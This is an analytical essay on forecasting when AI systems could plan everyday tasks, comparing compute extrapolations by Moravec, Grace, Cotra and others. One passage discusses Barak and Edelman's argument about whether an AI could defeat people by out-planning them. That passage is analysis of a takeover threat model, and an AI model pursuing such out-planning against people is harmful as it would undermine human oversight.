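If the planner deals with three areas of town separately, it needs:

78 scenarios × 10^14 FLOP ÷ 60 seconds = 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s

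The chip supplies nearly eight times that, so this plan is feasible now. But 10^15 may be only the advertised speed, and a chip that delivered a tenth of it would take 78 seconds and miss the deadline.

If the planner tries every order instead, it needs:

479,001,600 scenarios × 10^14 FLOP ÷ 60 seconds = 8 × 10^20 FLOP/s

That is about 800,000 times what the chip supplies, a gap of 19.6 doublings. If hardware doubles every two years and algorithms don't improve, closing the gap takes 39 years, until about 2066. If algorithmic efficiency also improves, doubling every year, the two trends together give 1.5 doublings a year and close the gap in 13 years, by about 2040.

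For the 78-scenario plan, the formula gives a negative wait of about six years at the hardware rate alone, meaning that a chip of this kind became fast enough in late 2020. This shows only that speed is no longer the obstacle. No language model of that time could have used the chip to plan the day, since even the later GPT-3.5 failed at formal planning.

The two dates are 45 years apart, although both are for the same errands, chip and model. The later date, 2066, is a forecast for a wasteful method, and nobody needs to wait for it, because dynamic programming finds the quickest order for the errands in under a millisecond.

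### Changing one input at a time

Exhaustive search is still useful for testing the formula, because its gap is large enough to show how each input affects the result. Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

| Change | Gap in doublings | Wait with hardware growth only | Wait if algorithms also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 39 years | 13 years |
| Fifteen errands instead of twelve | 31.0 | 62 years | 21 years |
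| Ten times the computation per scenario | 22.9 | 46 years | 15 years |
| A chip ten times as fast | 16.3 | 33 years | 11 years |
| Ten minutes instead of one | 16.3 | 33 years | 11 years |
| Hardware doubles every year | 19.6 | 20 years | 10 years |
| Hardware doubles every four years | 19.6 | 78 years | 16 years |
| Algorithms double every two years | 19.6 | 39 years | 20 years |

Adding three errands widens the gap by 11.4 doublings. A tenfold change in the computation per scenario, the chip's speed or the time allowed changes the gap by only 3.3 doublings. If all three changed tenfold in the direction that widens the gap, they would add ten doublings, still fewer than the three errands add.

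This sensitivity comes from the search method. For fifteen errands in three areas, the planner makes 366 evaluations instead of 78 and needs about 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which the chip can still deliver. So a forecaster who is unsure how long the list will be should first find out how the planner searches it.

The time allowed is often the easiest input to change. Asking for the plan eight hours ahead, before going to bed, gives the machine 480 times as long as asking one minute ahead. That equals 8.9 doublings, or about 18 years of hardware growth.

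The rate of hardware improvement matters much less when algorithms are improving quickly. If hardware is the only source of growth, lengthening its doubling time from two years to four doubles the wait. If algorithmic efficiency also doubles every year, the same change adds less than three years.

### Using ranges

Nobody knows these inputs precisely. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that each one lies between the limits below. (These are again illustrations, for a planner that searches more than a person does but doesn't try everything.)

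| Input | Easiest case | Middle | Hardest case | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | ±6.6 doublings |
| FLOP per scenario | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10^16 | ±3.3 doublings |
| FLOP/s the chip delivers | 10^15 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^14 | ±1.7 doublings |

With 60 seconds allowed, the middle values leave a gap of nine doublings, or six years at 1.5 doublings a year. Adding the three effects would give a range of ±11.6 doublings, but that assumes that everything goes wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, their squares add instead:

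√(6.6² + 3.3² + 1.7²) = 7.6

The forecaster can then be 80% confident that the gap is between 1.4 and 16.6 doublings, which means a wait of one to eleven years. The growth rate is also uncertain. If it is between 1 and 2.25 doublings a year, a gap of exactly nine doublings takes four to nine years to close. Combining both uncertainties gives a range of about one to twelve and a half years, with a median just under six.

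Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about the number of scenarios. If the forecaster knew that number exactly, the wait at 1.5 doublings a year would be about 3.5 to 8.5 years, a range half as wide as before. Better data on chips would barely narrow the spread.

The errors are probably not independent, though. A simulation that draws the number of scenarios and the computation per scenario separately will sometimes combine a million scenarios with 10^16 FLOP each, which no sensible planner would use. Linking the two inputs narrows the range.

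Failures are also evidence about how much computation is required. In its 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI lowered the probability of requirements below about 10^25 FLOP because a training run of that size had not produced transformative AI. Similarly, if planners with 10^17 FLOP per decision keep failing the errand test, then 10^16 becomes a less plausible requirement, or something other than computation is missing.

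### When growth slows

Growth rates are unlikely to stay constant for decades. Suppose both trends continue for four years, and algorithmic efficiency then doubles every two years instead of every year. The first four years supply six doublings, and the other 13.6 arrive at one a year, so exhaustive search of the twelve errands becomes feasible after 17.6 years instead of 13. If hardware progress also slows after the first four years, to a doubling every four years, the search becomes feasible after about 22 years.

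A gradual decline in the growth rate can cause a longer delay. If growth starts at 1.5 doublings a year and falls by 5% each year, the 19.6 doublings take about 21 years. If it falls by 10% each year, future growth totals only 1.5 ÷ 0.1 = 15 doublings, so hardware never reaches the required 19.6.

The 2066 date relied on hardware alone, and for a similar reason hardware may never reach the required efficiency. Running exhaustive search on the same power would take 19.6 doublings of an H100's efficiency, but physical limits allow only about 18 for a chip that erases a thousand bits per operation.

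Epoch AI's model handles limits with a formula:

value reached = limit × (1 − e^(−value without a limit ÷ limit))

The formula barely changes growth far below the limit but flattens it near the limit. If effective compute can grow at most a million-fold, the formula delays exhaustive search, which needs 800,000-fold growth, only from 13.1 years to 13.7. If the limit is 700,000-fold, exhaustive search never becomes feasible. A small disagreement about a distant limit can therefore determine whether the forecast gives a date at all.

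Limits of this kind probably explain much of the lopsidedness in Epoch AI's results. Its simulations gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2029 and 90% only by 2084. In 9% of them, it hadn't arrived by 2100. Epoch AI warned that extrapolating trends this way can exaggerate the chance of very late dates, and it didn't present the results as its overall view.

### Small errors in long plans

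All these dates assume that computation is the obstacle. One reason to doubt it is that a long plan depends on many predictions, and a few wrong ones can ruin it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, observed in 2022 that a model with a 5% chance of error may go "off the rails" in a conversation of more than 20 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is:

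0.95^20 = 0.36

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to s, where p is its accuracy on each step:

number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of completing about 13 steps without an error. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% lets the model complete ten times as many steps, although it looks trivial on a test of single steps.

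Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant over a long task. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as words were presented. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. When the researchers edited the record of earlier answers to include more mistakes, the models made more new ones. An errand planner with this weakness would plan the afternoon less accurately if it had already made mistakes in planning the morning.

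More computation helped. Larger models completed more steps, although they were no less prone to copying their own mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided that problem. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude-4 Sonnet, the next best of the 2025 models tested, completed 432. By the formula, a model needs 99.97% accuracy per step to have an even chance of completing 2,100 steps.

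More computation is only one way to make models better at long tasks. *LEAD* (2026) reports that larger models make fewer mistakes on single steps, but that size alone doesn't stop errors from compounding. Dividing the task so that the model handled each step in isolation helped most. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, finds that the same model can complete longer tasks when it has better software around it to manage its memory, run its tools and help it recover from failures. Nobody has yet separated the software's contribution from the model's. If much of the progress in long plans comes from such software, hardware trends are a poor guide to the date.

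The software can also introduce errors. Many systems summarise their earlier work to save space, and Chen and colleagues describe research in which the summaries dropped safety rules that hadn't yet come up. A summary of the errands could omit the instruction not to leave the vegetables in a warm car.

The 36% figure is only a starting point. Chen and colleagues found no well-tested general theory of how performance declines over long tasks. Errors sometimes come in bursts, and some systems either do well or fail completely, so an average describes neither outcome. Many errors are also harmless. For example, a plan can still work if the queue at the florist takes seven minutes instead of the predicted five.

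Where more computation can improve accuracy, the requirement should include the computation needed to do so. Barak suggests that dividing the error rate by k takes scaling up by a factor of k^a, where a is greater than 1. If a is 2, a value chosen for illustration, cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 1% takes a 25-fold increase, or 4.6 doublings. The chance of a fully correct 20-step forecast then rises from 36% to 82%.

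More search doesn't make the planner's model more accurate. If the model has the wrong closing time for the vet, calling the vet would help more than doubling the search another ten times. More search can also make random errors more harmful, because the planner picks whichever scenario looks best, and a scenario can look best because the model misjudged it. Suppose every order of the errands really takes equally long, and the model's estimates are typically off by ten minutes, independently for each order. The best of 78 orders will look about 24 minutes quicker than it is, and the best of half a billion will look about an hour quicker. Real orders share many of the same trips, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still grow with the amount of search.

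### Whether planning further ahead keeps paying

Even a planner with an excellent world model may gain little from looking years ahead. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as plans get longer, and that past some horizon the most sophisticated planner does no better than a rule of thumb. They compare planning to weather forecasting, where elaborate simulations easily beat simple rules over a period of days, but the best forecast much further ahead is close to the seasonal average, which anybody can look up.

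Their essay asks whether an AI could defeat people by out-planning them when those people have AI tools of their own. The claim about horizons also applies to the job offer. A machine might predict the first month's commute very well, but its guess about whether the company will survive for ten years may be little better than the average survival rate for such companies. Extra doublings of computation would not improve its predictions for the later years. People can't predict those years either, so the claim limits how far a machine could surpass them but is no reason to estimate a later date for matching them. It hardly affects the errands, which are over by the evening.

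Barak and Edelman support their claim with scores from Swedish army entrance exams. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if fast information processing were the key to running a company, chief executives should come from the top 0.1%.

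This is weak evidence because companies also want charm, experience and stamina in a chief executive, and choosing people for those qualities lowers their average test score even if a higher score always helps. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* made this objection. Edelman, replying as benedelman, agreed that the point about chief executives might be the article's weakest, and said the lack of good evidence was a major source of his uncertainty about the whole thesis.

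Another commenter objected to the comparison with chaotic systems like the weather because those systems settle into a stable long-run pattern, while wealth and technology have kept growing. The commenter argued that a planner can therefore still build on wealth and technology over long periods. The essay's defence was that a simple baseline captures the predictable part of such growth and the rest is noise. Neither side had measured how much of the future such a baseline captures, and the amount probably differs between, for example, the price of a flat and a friend's career.

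Small advantages can also decide contests. A trader who predicts prices slightly better than everyone else can make a fortune, and an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead may win a battle. So even if extra computation improves accuracy less and less, the practical benefit need not shrink. This matters for the job offer if she is negotiating against someone, but not for collecting the dog's medicine, where she has no competitor.

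For everyday decisions, a better reply is that people can revise their plans. She can rent out her flat for a year, see how the job goes and decide again, without having to predict ten years in the new city. Planning a short way ahead also takes far less computation. With three options at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion complete sequences. Looking four steps ahead and replanning after every step means evaluating at most 20 × 81 = 1,620 four-step sequences. At 95% accuracy per step, each four-step forecast is entirely right 81% of the time, compared with 36% for the 20-step one.

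Revision works only while the mistake is reversible. If she sells the flat and prices rise, she may not be able to buy it back. A planner that relies on revision must recognise which choices close off others and look further ahead before making those.

### Signs of an unsound estimate

Several faults are visible without redoing the whole calculation:

- The estimate names a year but leaves out the task, the time allowed or the price of the machine.
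- It counts every possible sequence and never asks whether a sensible planner would search that way.
- It uses advertised chip speeds. In 2022, Barak calculated from peak speed how many times a dollar could run a large model, and the result was about a hundred times what he thought realistic. That error is worth 6.6 doublings.
- Its growth rates imply an impossible chip, or more spending than the world economy could supply, before the forecast date.
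- It gives a single year, although a reasonable change in one input would move that year by decades.
- It puts the date in the past and doesn't explain why no such planner exists.
- Its range covers the inputs but not the chance that computation is the wrong obstacle. If a forecaster is 70% sure that computation is what's missing, and the formula gives a 90% chance of success within twelve and a half years, the formula supports a probability of only 63%.

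## How published extrapolations have fared

In the 1970s, Moravec began publishing dates by which he expected human-level machines. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how and why those dates changed. He raised his estimate of the brain's computing power twice, tenfold each time, while the expected date moved from the 1980s to about 2030.

| When he made the forecast | Brain estimate (operations a second) | Machine he had in mind | Date |
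|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons labs made | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The first estimate compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits. For the second, he scaled up his retina calculation by the number of neurons, and for the third, he scaled it up by volume.

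The growing brain estimate explains less than a quarter of the delay. In 1974 Moravec found that transistors were getting 100 times cheaper every decade, which is one doubling every year and a half. If "a few billion dollars" means three billion, the two changes between the first forecast and the last are worth:

brain estimate: 100 times higher = 6.6 doublings = 10 years

price of the machine: 3 million times lower = 21.5 doublings = 32 years

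Together they account for 42 of the 46 years. Moravec no longer expected a government to pay for the machine, and instead forecast when a household could afford it. He argued, in a passage Katja Grace quotes in her 2015 forecast for AI Impacts, that nobody would waste a computer worth tens of millions of dollars on work that any person can do. He didn't foresee that one expensive data centre could serve millions of people, many of whom use it for ordinary tasks such as planning a holiday.

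His last price forecast has held up well. At the end of 2025, about $1,100 bought AI chips with an advertised speed of 10^14 FLOP/s. A complete computer costs more and would have far less memory than he thought a brain needed, but his date should look about right by 2030.

Human-level intelligence didn't arrive when hardware reached an early estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2004, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10^13 operations a second. That was enough to match a human brain by Moravec's estimate from the 1980s, though he had raised the estimate by 2004.

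### Robots that rehearse and robots that reason

Moravec's robot forecasts come closest to a date for everyday planning, because he expected his third generation of robots to simulate tasks before doing them.

In 1999 Moravec expected the first generation of robots, able to do almost any simple chore, by 2010, and robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He allowed 30 to 40 years for computers to become a million times more powerful, which means doubling every 18 to 24 months, although he thought their power had doubled every year in the 1990s. The timeline in his slides, *Robots*, puts the chore robots at 2020 and robots as competent as larger mammals at 2030. The rehearsing and reasoning robots come in the decades after the chore robots, without specific dates.

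The predicted dates for rehearsing and reasoning robots are still in the future, but the chore robots are late. In 2026, Figure's robot completed 56% of its trials on three kinds of chore. Moravec reported that industrial customers wanted six months without trouble and rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner.

A shortage of computation can't easily explain the delay. Moravec assigned the first generation of robots 5,000 MIPS, and $1,100 worth of chips now has an advertised speed about 20,000 times that and 20 times what he assigned the third generation. He accepted that if robots still lacked some animal or human skill once they had enough computing power to match a whole brain, then brains must have some ability that computers lack. This hasn't been fully tested, because few robots carry that much computing power and their hands are still clumsy.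 Still, household robots give little support to forecasting ability from processor speed.

The abilities have also come in a different order than Moravec predicted. He imagined that a third-generation robot, asked why there were candles on the table, would consult its simulation of the household and reply that its owner likes candlelit dinners. A language model can give that kind of answer today, and the best ones solve formal planning problems that few people could, an ability he assigned to the fourth generation. Reliably clearing the table, which he assigned to the first generation, is harder. A machine may therefore be able to plan the day of twelve errands years before a robot can carry out the plan.

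### Brain-sized hardware at human wages

Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would cost $100 an hour, about what a well-paid person earns. She used several published estimates of the brain's computing power and assumed that computation would become ten times cheaper every four years.

| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year it reaches $100 an hour |
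|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | About 2009 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | About 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simulating spikes | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, adding the electrical behaviour of neurons | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, adding the cells' chemistry | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

Her headline range of 2027 to 2055 covers the three estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who had studied how to emulate a brain in software. The 28-year spread comes entirely from how much detail the emulation needs.

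Two years later, her organisation, AI Impacts, reconsidered the growth rate in *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), which reports that hardware had recently taken 10 to 16 years to become ten times cheaper. At that pace, the 2027 date would have moved to between 2045 and 2063. AI Impacts used a range of rates that included the slow recent one and the faster long-term one, and gave a 30% chance that brain-equivalent hardware at human cost already existed, 45% that it would arrive by 2040 and 25% that it would come later.

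The faster rate was closer to what happened. At Grace's price of $3 for a billion FLOP/s, a dollar bought about 3.3 × 10^8 FLOP/s in 2015. At the end of 2025 it bought about 9 × 10^10 at advertised speeds. That is 270 times as much, or a tenfold improvement roughly every four and a half years. Some of that gain comes from chips that do less precise arithmetic, which suits neural networks but not every program.

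At $100 an hour, three years of continuous work would pay for $2.6 million of hardware. That now buys about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s at advertised speeds, so Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s is affordable even if the chips reach only a tenth of those speeds. Hardware for the 10^18 estimate is still about four times too expensive, even at advertised speeds. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, that hardware will become affordable in about 2029 at advertised speeds and 2035 at a tenth of them. Grace's date of 2027 was therefore a little early.

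Grace pointed out that it would also be evidence if these dates passed uneventfully. She wrote that if hardware mattered much more than software and Moravec's brain estimate was right, the robot revolution would have happened by 2015. It hadn't, so at least one of those beliefs was wrong.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer could afford to *train* a transformative model. She estimated the required training compute from several biological comparisons, or "anchors", such as the computation in a human brain or in all of evolution. The most important anchors assumed a neural network that used about as much computation as a brain, and their estimates depended heavily on the length of the tasks the network had to learn.

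In simplified form:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

The seconds per data point are the *effective horizon length*, the amount of experience the model needs before it can tell whether a change in its behaviour helped. A model that predicts the next word finds out immediately. A model that learns only from how whole days of errands turn out has to get to the evening first. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the model uses 10^15 FLOP per second and needs 10^12 data points:

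next word, one second: 10^27 FLOP

day of errands, six and a half hours: 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP

job offer, judged after a year: 3 × 10^34 FLOP

Moving from words to errands adds 14.5 doublings, and moving from words to job offers adds 25. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback takes less than a second, with running a company, where it takes months or years. The difference could be as large as a factor of 10^8. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes Cotra's longest case, in which a single data point covers several years. Her median requirement for brain-like networks ranged from about 10^31 FLOP at short horizons to about 10^38 at long ones.

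A developer may be able to avoid most of this increase by training mostly on short tasks and using only a little data from long ones, as *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests. In the illustration, training on 10^12 words and then on a million full days of errands would take only about 2% more computation than training on the words alone. Language models have developed in roughly this way. They learn mostly by predicting text, and they can now complete software tasks that take people many hours. This is good evidence that training compute needn't grow in proportion to the length of the task, although nobody has yet shown the same for decisions whose results take years to appear.

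Cotra divided 90% of the weight among several anchors and horizons and kept 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were too low. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, she said that the resulting estimates of the computation required covered about 22 orders of magnitude, or 73 doublings. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review of her report by the blogger Scott Alexander, she gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

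### The growth rate that was too low

Alexander revisited the forecast six years later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relies on John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data with the growth rates used by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023. Cotra and Davidson expected effective training compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. The main error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by 30% a year but which tripled each year.

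Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared programs that classify images. By 2019, the best one needed 44 times less training compute to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on that benchmark, which they couldn't do with a transformative model that didn't exist yet.

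Her choice of benchmark contributed more to the error than her cautious adjustment did. A halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 1.7× a year, so even without the adjustment her rate would have been far below 3×. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while progress at the frontier was much faster. The chess comparisons also showed that measuring progress at the wrong level of performance can mislead.

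A rough calculation shows how much the rate matters. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to the requirement as about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant rates, covering it would take:

at 3.6× a year: 21.6 years

at 3.6× a year with only the algorithmic rate corrected: 13.1 years

at 10.7× a year: 11.7 years

Correcting one input removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years between the two forecasts. Cotra's own median was later than 2042, partly because she expected growth to slow. When Crox put Epoch AI's rates into Davidson's version, which also accounts for AI speeding up research, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

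Alexander says that 2030 fits the current mood, but this is weak confirmation because people's expectations respond to the same growth in computing that went into the model. Part of the measured growth also came from longer training runs, which can't keep lengthening for many more years. The record shows that Cotra's growth rate was wrong, but it is still unknown whether her estimate of the computation required was right.

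She had tested how sensitive the date was to her assumptions, but the model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for key rates instead of distributions. Using a single growth rate leaves the uncertainty about that rate out of the forecast, even if the range for the computation requirement is wide.

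### Whether brains are the right comparison

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that machines will use computation so differently from brains that the amount a brain uses is almost no help in predicting when AI will arrive. He compared this method to forecasting from energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could first draw 20 watts.

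In his view, the computation required falls as people learn more about building minds. More hardware raises the supply, so the two should eventually meet. But nobody can plot how the requirement falls, so even a careful graph of hardware isn't enough to predict when that will happen.

The errands example partly supports him, since dynamic programming can order twelve stops with a tiny fraction of the computation a brain performs in ten minutes. But the energy comparison goes too far, because more computation has improved language models fairly predictably, while more electricity doesn't make a fixed program plan better. Alexander similarly says that progress has mostly followed the growth in effective compute, as Cotra assumed it would.

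Yudkowsky also expected someone to discover a new approach before 2050 if the existing one proved too slow. Alexander sees no such discovery so far. The closest he finds is the 2024 arrival of models that use more test-time compute, a change he considers too small to upset the forecast.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, disagrees. It estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the last. Much of the improvement came from longer reasoning, which a model of training compute alone couldn't have predicted. A commenter answered that longer reasoning was worth about two years of progress and that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people. Redwood Research estimates the cost at about 3% of a person's pay, so it is still well below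 the cost of hiring people, at least for software.

The reply also criticises averaging over the anchors. Averaging helps when several sound methods give noisy answers to the same question, but not when the methods are unsound. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor, for instance, is done by nematode worms. Alexander defends the averaging on the grounds that the extreme anchors cancel out and leave the date almost unchanged. That may be true of the median, but the extremes still determine how much probability the forecast gives to very early and very late dates.

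### Counting failures before a success

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a much later date. It measures intelligence by how many wrong answers a system gives before it reaches the right one. A planner that guessed the order of the errands at random might fail hundreds of millions of times, while a good one would fail rarely, and never many times in a row.

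They look at how quickly large numbers of failures become rare. If the chance of exactly x failures is proportional to x^−α, then α is the *decay rate*. When α is 2, a hundred failures are a hundredth as likely as ten, and when α is 3, a thousandth. The decay rate determines three levels:

- Limited, with α up to 2: both the average number of failures and its variance are infinite.
- Capable, with α above 2 and up to 3: the average is finite, but the variance is infinite, so the system sometimes fails a huge number of times.
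- Autonomous, with α above 3: both are finite, and the system can find answers reliably without supervision.

Real lists of answers are finite, so neither quantity can literally be infinite. Zhan and colleagues treat a search as infinite when it tries almost every answer.

Language models scored every possible next word in a passage written by a person, instead of making repeated attempts. The number of failures was the number of words a model scored above the one the person had written. For example, if the passage is "After the florist, she went to the" and the next word is "newsstand", a model that scores "vet", "bank" and "hospital" higher has failed three times, although all three could be sensible next stops.

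Zhan and colleagues recognise that this overcounts failures. They assume that the number of attempts needed to reach one particular answer is proportional to the number needed to reach any correct answer, in which case the decay rate stays the same. They say they haven't verified this assumption.

They then measured the decay rates of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models did better, and the results lay roughly on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. They extended the line to a decay rate of 3 to estimate the size needed for the Autonomous level. They assumed that the largest trainable model had 10^12 parameters and that hardware progress would double this limit every 18 months.

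| Kind of text | Parameters needed | Projected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, law and code | 10^18 | About 30 years |
| Factual questions, patents, academic papers | 10^21 | About 40 years |
| General text from the internet | 10^26 | About 70 years |

The last wait would end in about 2095. Just holding 10^26 parameters in memory would take 5 × 10^15 H100 chips, which would cost about 40 million times Apple's market value.

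### How far the line can stretch

The largest model tested was 144 times the size of the smallest. The projection extends to 10^26 parameters, which is 1.4 × 10^15 times the size of the largest model. On a logarithmic scale, that distance is about seven times the range of the data, so even a small error in the slope would change the answer enormously.

The fit within each model also covers a narrow range. Zhan and colleagues calculated decay rates from cases with 10 to 100 failures, where the power law fits almost perfectly. The results curve below 10 failures and scatter above 100. But the average and variance depend on the longest runs of failures, which are the rarest and have the poorest data.

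On several kinds of text, the largest models also fell below the line. If that continues, the required size is greater than 10^26. Zhan and colleagues chose the straight line as an optimistic assumption, expecting better training methods to bring large models back up to it.

The extrapolations otherwise assume that methods don't improve, so the waits they project are too long. Going from 10^12 to 10^26 parameters takes 46.5 doublings, or 70 years of hardware progress alone. If better methods also cut the required size threefold each year, the two together would supply about 2.25 doublings a year, and the wait would fall to 21 years. The threefold rate is only an illustration, because past progress has reduced the data needed more than the number of parameters.

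The hardware assumption, by contrast, makes the wait too short. Larger models usually need more training data. If data grow in proportion to model size, doubling the parameters takes four times the training compute, so when available compute doubles every 18 months, model size doubles only every three years. The wait then becomes 140 years instead of 70. Since two reasonable corrections give waits of 21 and 140 years, the published figure deserves little weight as a date.

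Newer models cast more doubt on what the test measures. Zhan and colleagues concluded that the models they tested could hardly do basic addition and subtraction, but their method scored the answer directly, without letting the models write out their working. Reasoning models can write it out, and GPT-5 kept a running total through more than 2,100 steps, while GPT-5.2 solved about 27% of FrontierMath. These results don't measure decay rates, so they don't establish where the newer models would fall on the line. But they show that models can become useful at mathematics long before the 2050s, when the paper projects that they will be large enough to do it autonomously.

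The Autonomous level is not the same as human level, and Zhan and colleagues allow that people may fall short of it on some tasks. A forecaster who uses 2095 as the date for human-level planning assumes that people reach the Autonomous level and that guessing someone else's next word is a good measure of planning.

### What slower growth in computing would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025, starts from measured ability instead of a brain. It treats a model's time horizon as a function of its effective training compute:

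time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

Algorithmic efficiency in turn depends on experimental compute, with an allowance for new ideas becoming harder to find. If the compute for experiments and for training grows at the same rate, then:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth

The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If compute grew half as fast, the horizon would too, doubling about every fourteen months.

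The researchers checked part of this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family were trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single slope relating horizon to compute explained about 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training data. The relationship flattened slightly for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

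The model's figures for future compute growth are based on OpenAI's own projections of its spending. Under these projections, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. In the model, AI systems reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than the simple trend implies. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for three years and every fourteen months after that. A target ten doublings away then arrives almost three years late, and one thirteen doublings away arrives about four and a half years late.

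The forecast is barely a year old and its predicted slowdown hasn't begun, so its central claim remains untested. If The Information's report of models completing week-long tasks is correct, early progress is ahead of the forecast. A month is about four weeks, so reaching month-long tasks would take two more doublings. At seven months each, that would happen in early 2028, before even the trend's date of 2029. However, it is unclear from the report how often the models succeed.

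The basic model leaves out labour, both human and automated. With human labour added as an input, halving the growth in compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, as long as staff numbers keep growing at their recent pace. A large automated workforce could make a much bigger difference.

### Which inputs caused the largest errors

| Forecast | Requirement | Growth assumed | Date | Outcome by late 2026 |
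|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1999 | 10^14 instructions a second | Doubling every 18 to 24 months | Human-level robots by 2040 | Hardware roughly on schedule, chore robots late |
| Grace, 2015 | 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s | Ten times cheaper every four years | 2027 to 2055 | Earliest date likely to slip to 2029 or later |
| Cotra, 2020 | Spread over 22 orders of magnitude | 3.6× a year | 50% by 2052 | Effective compute grew 10.7× a year |
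| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | 10^26 parameters | Doubling every 18 months | About 2095 | Too early to judge, but the target is doubtful |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025 | Month-long tasks at 50% | Follows OpenAI's spending plans | 2033 | Possibly ahead, but the slowdown hasn't started |

The extrapolations erred least on hardware prices. Moravec's 1990s forecast for a $1,000 machine was accurate to within a few years, and Grace's growth rate was nearly right over a decade. The assumed price at which someone would use the machine mattered much more, since changing it moved Moravec's date by about 32 years.

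The estimate of required computation produces the widest ranges, such as the 28 years between Grace's dates. Nobody can say how far off that estimate was, because the true figure is still unknown.

Among the inputs that researchers have since measured, algorithmic progress caused the largest error, accounting for most of the gap between Cotra's growth rate and the real one. Moravec's chore robots were due in 2010 and are still in trials, which suggests a worse problem that no growth rate can correct. He assumed that enough computation would bring the ability with it. Cotra's median, by contrast, now looks too late, so adding or subtracting a standard number of years would not have corrected both forecasts.
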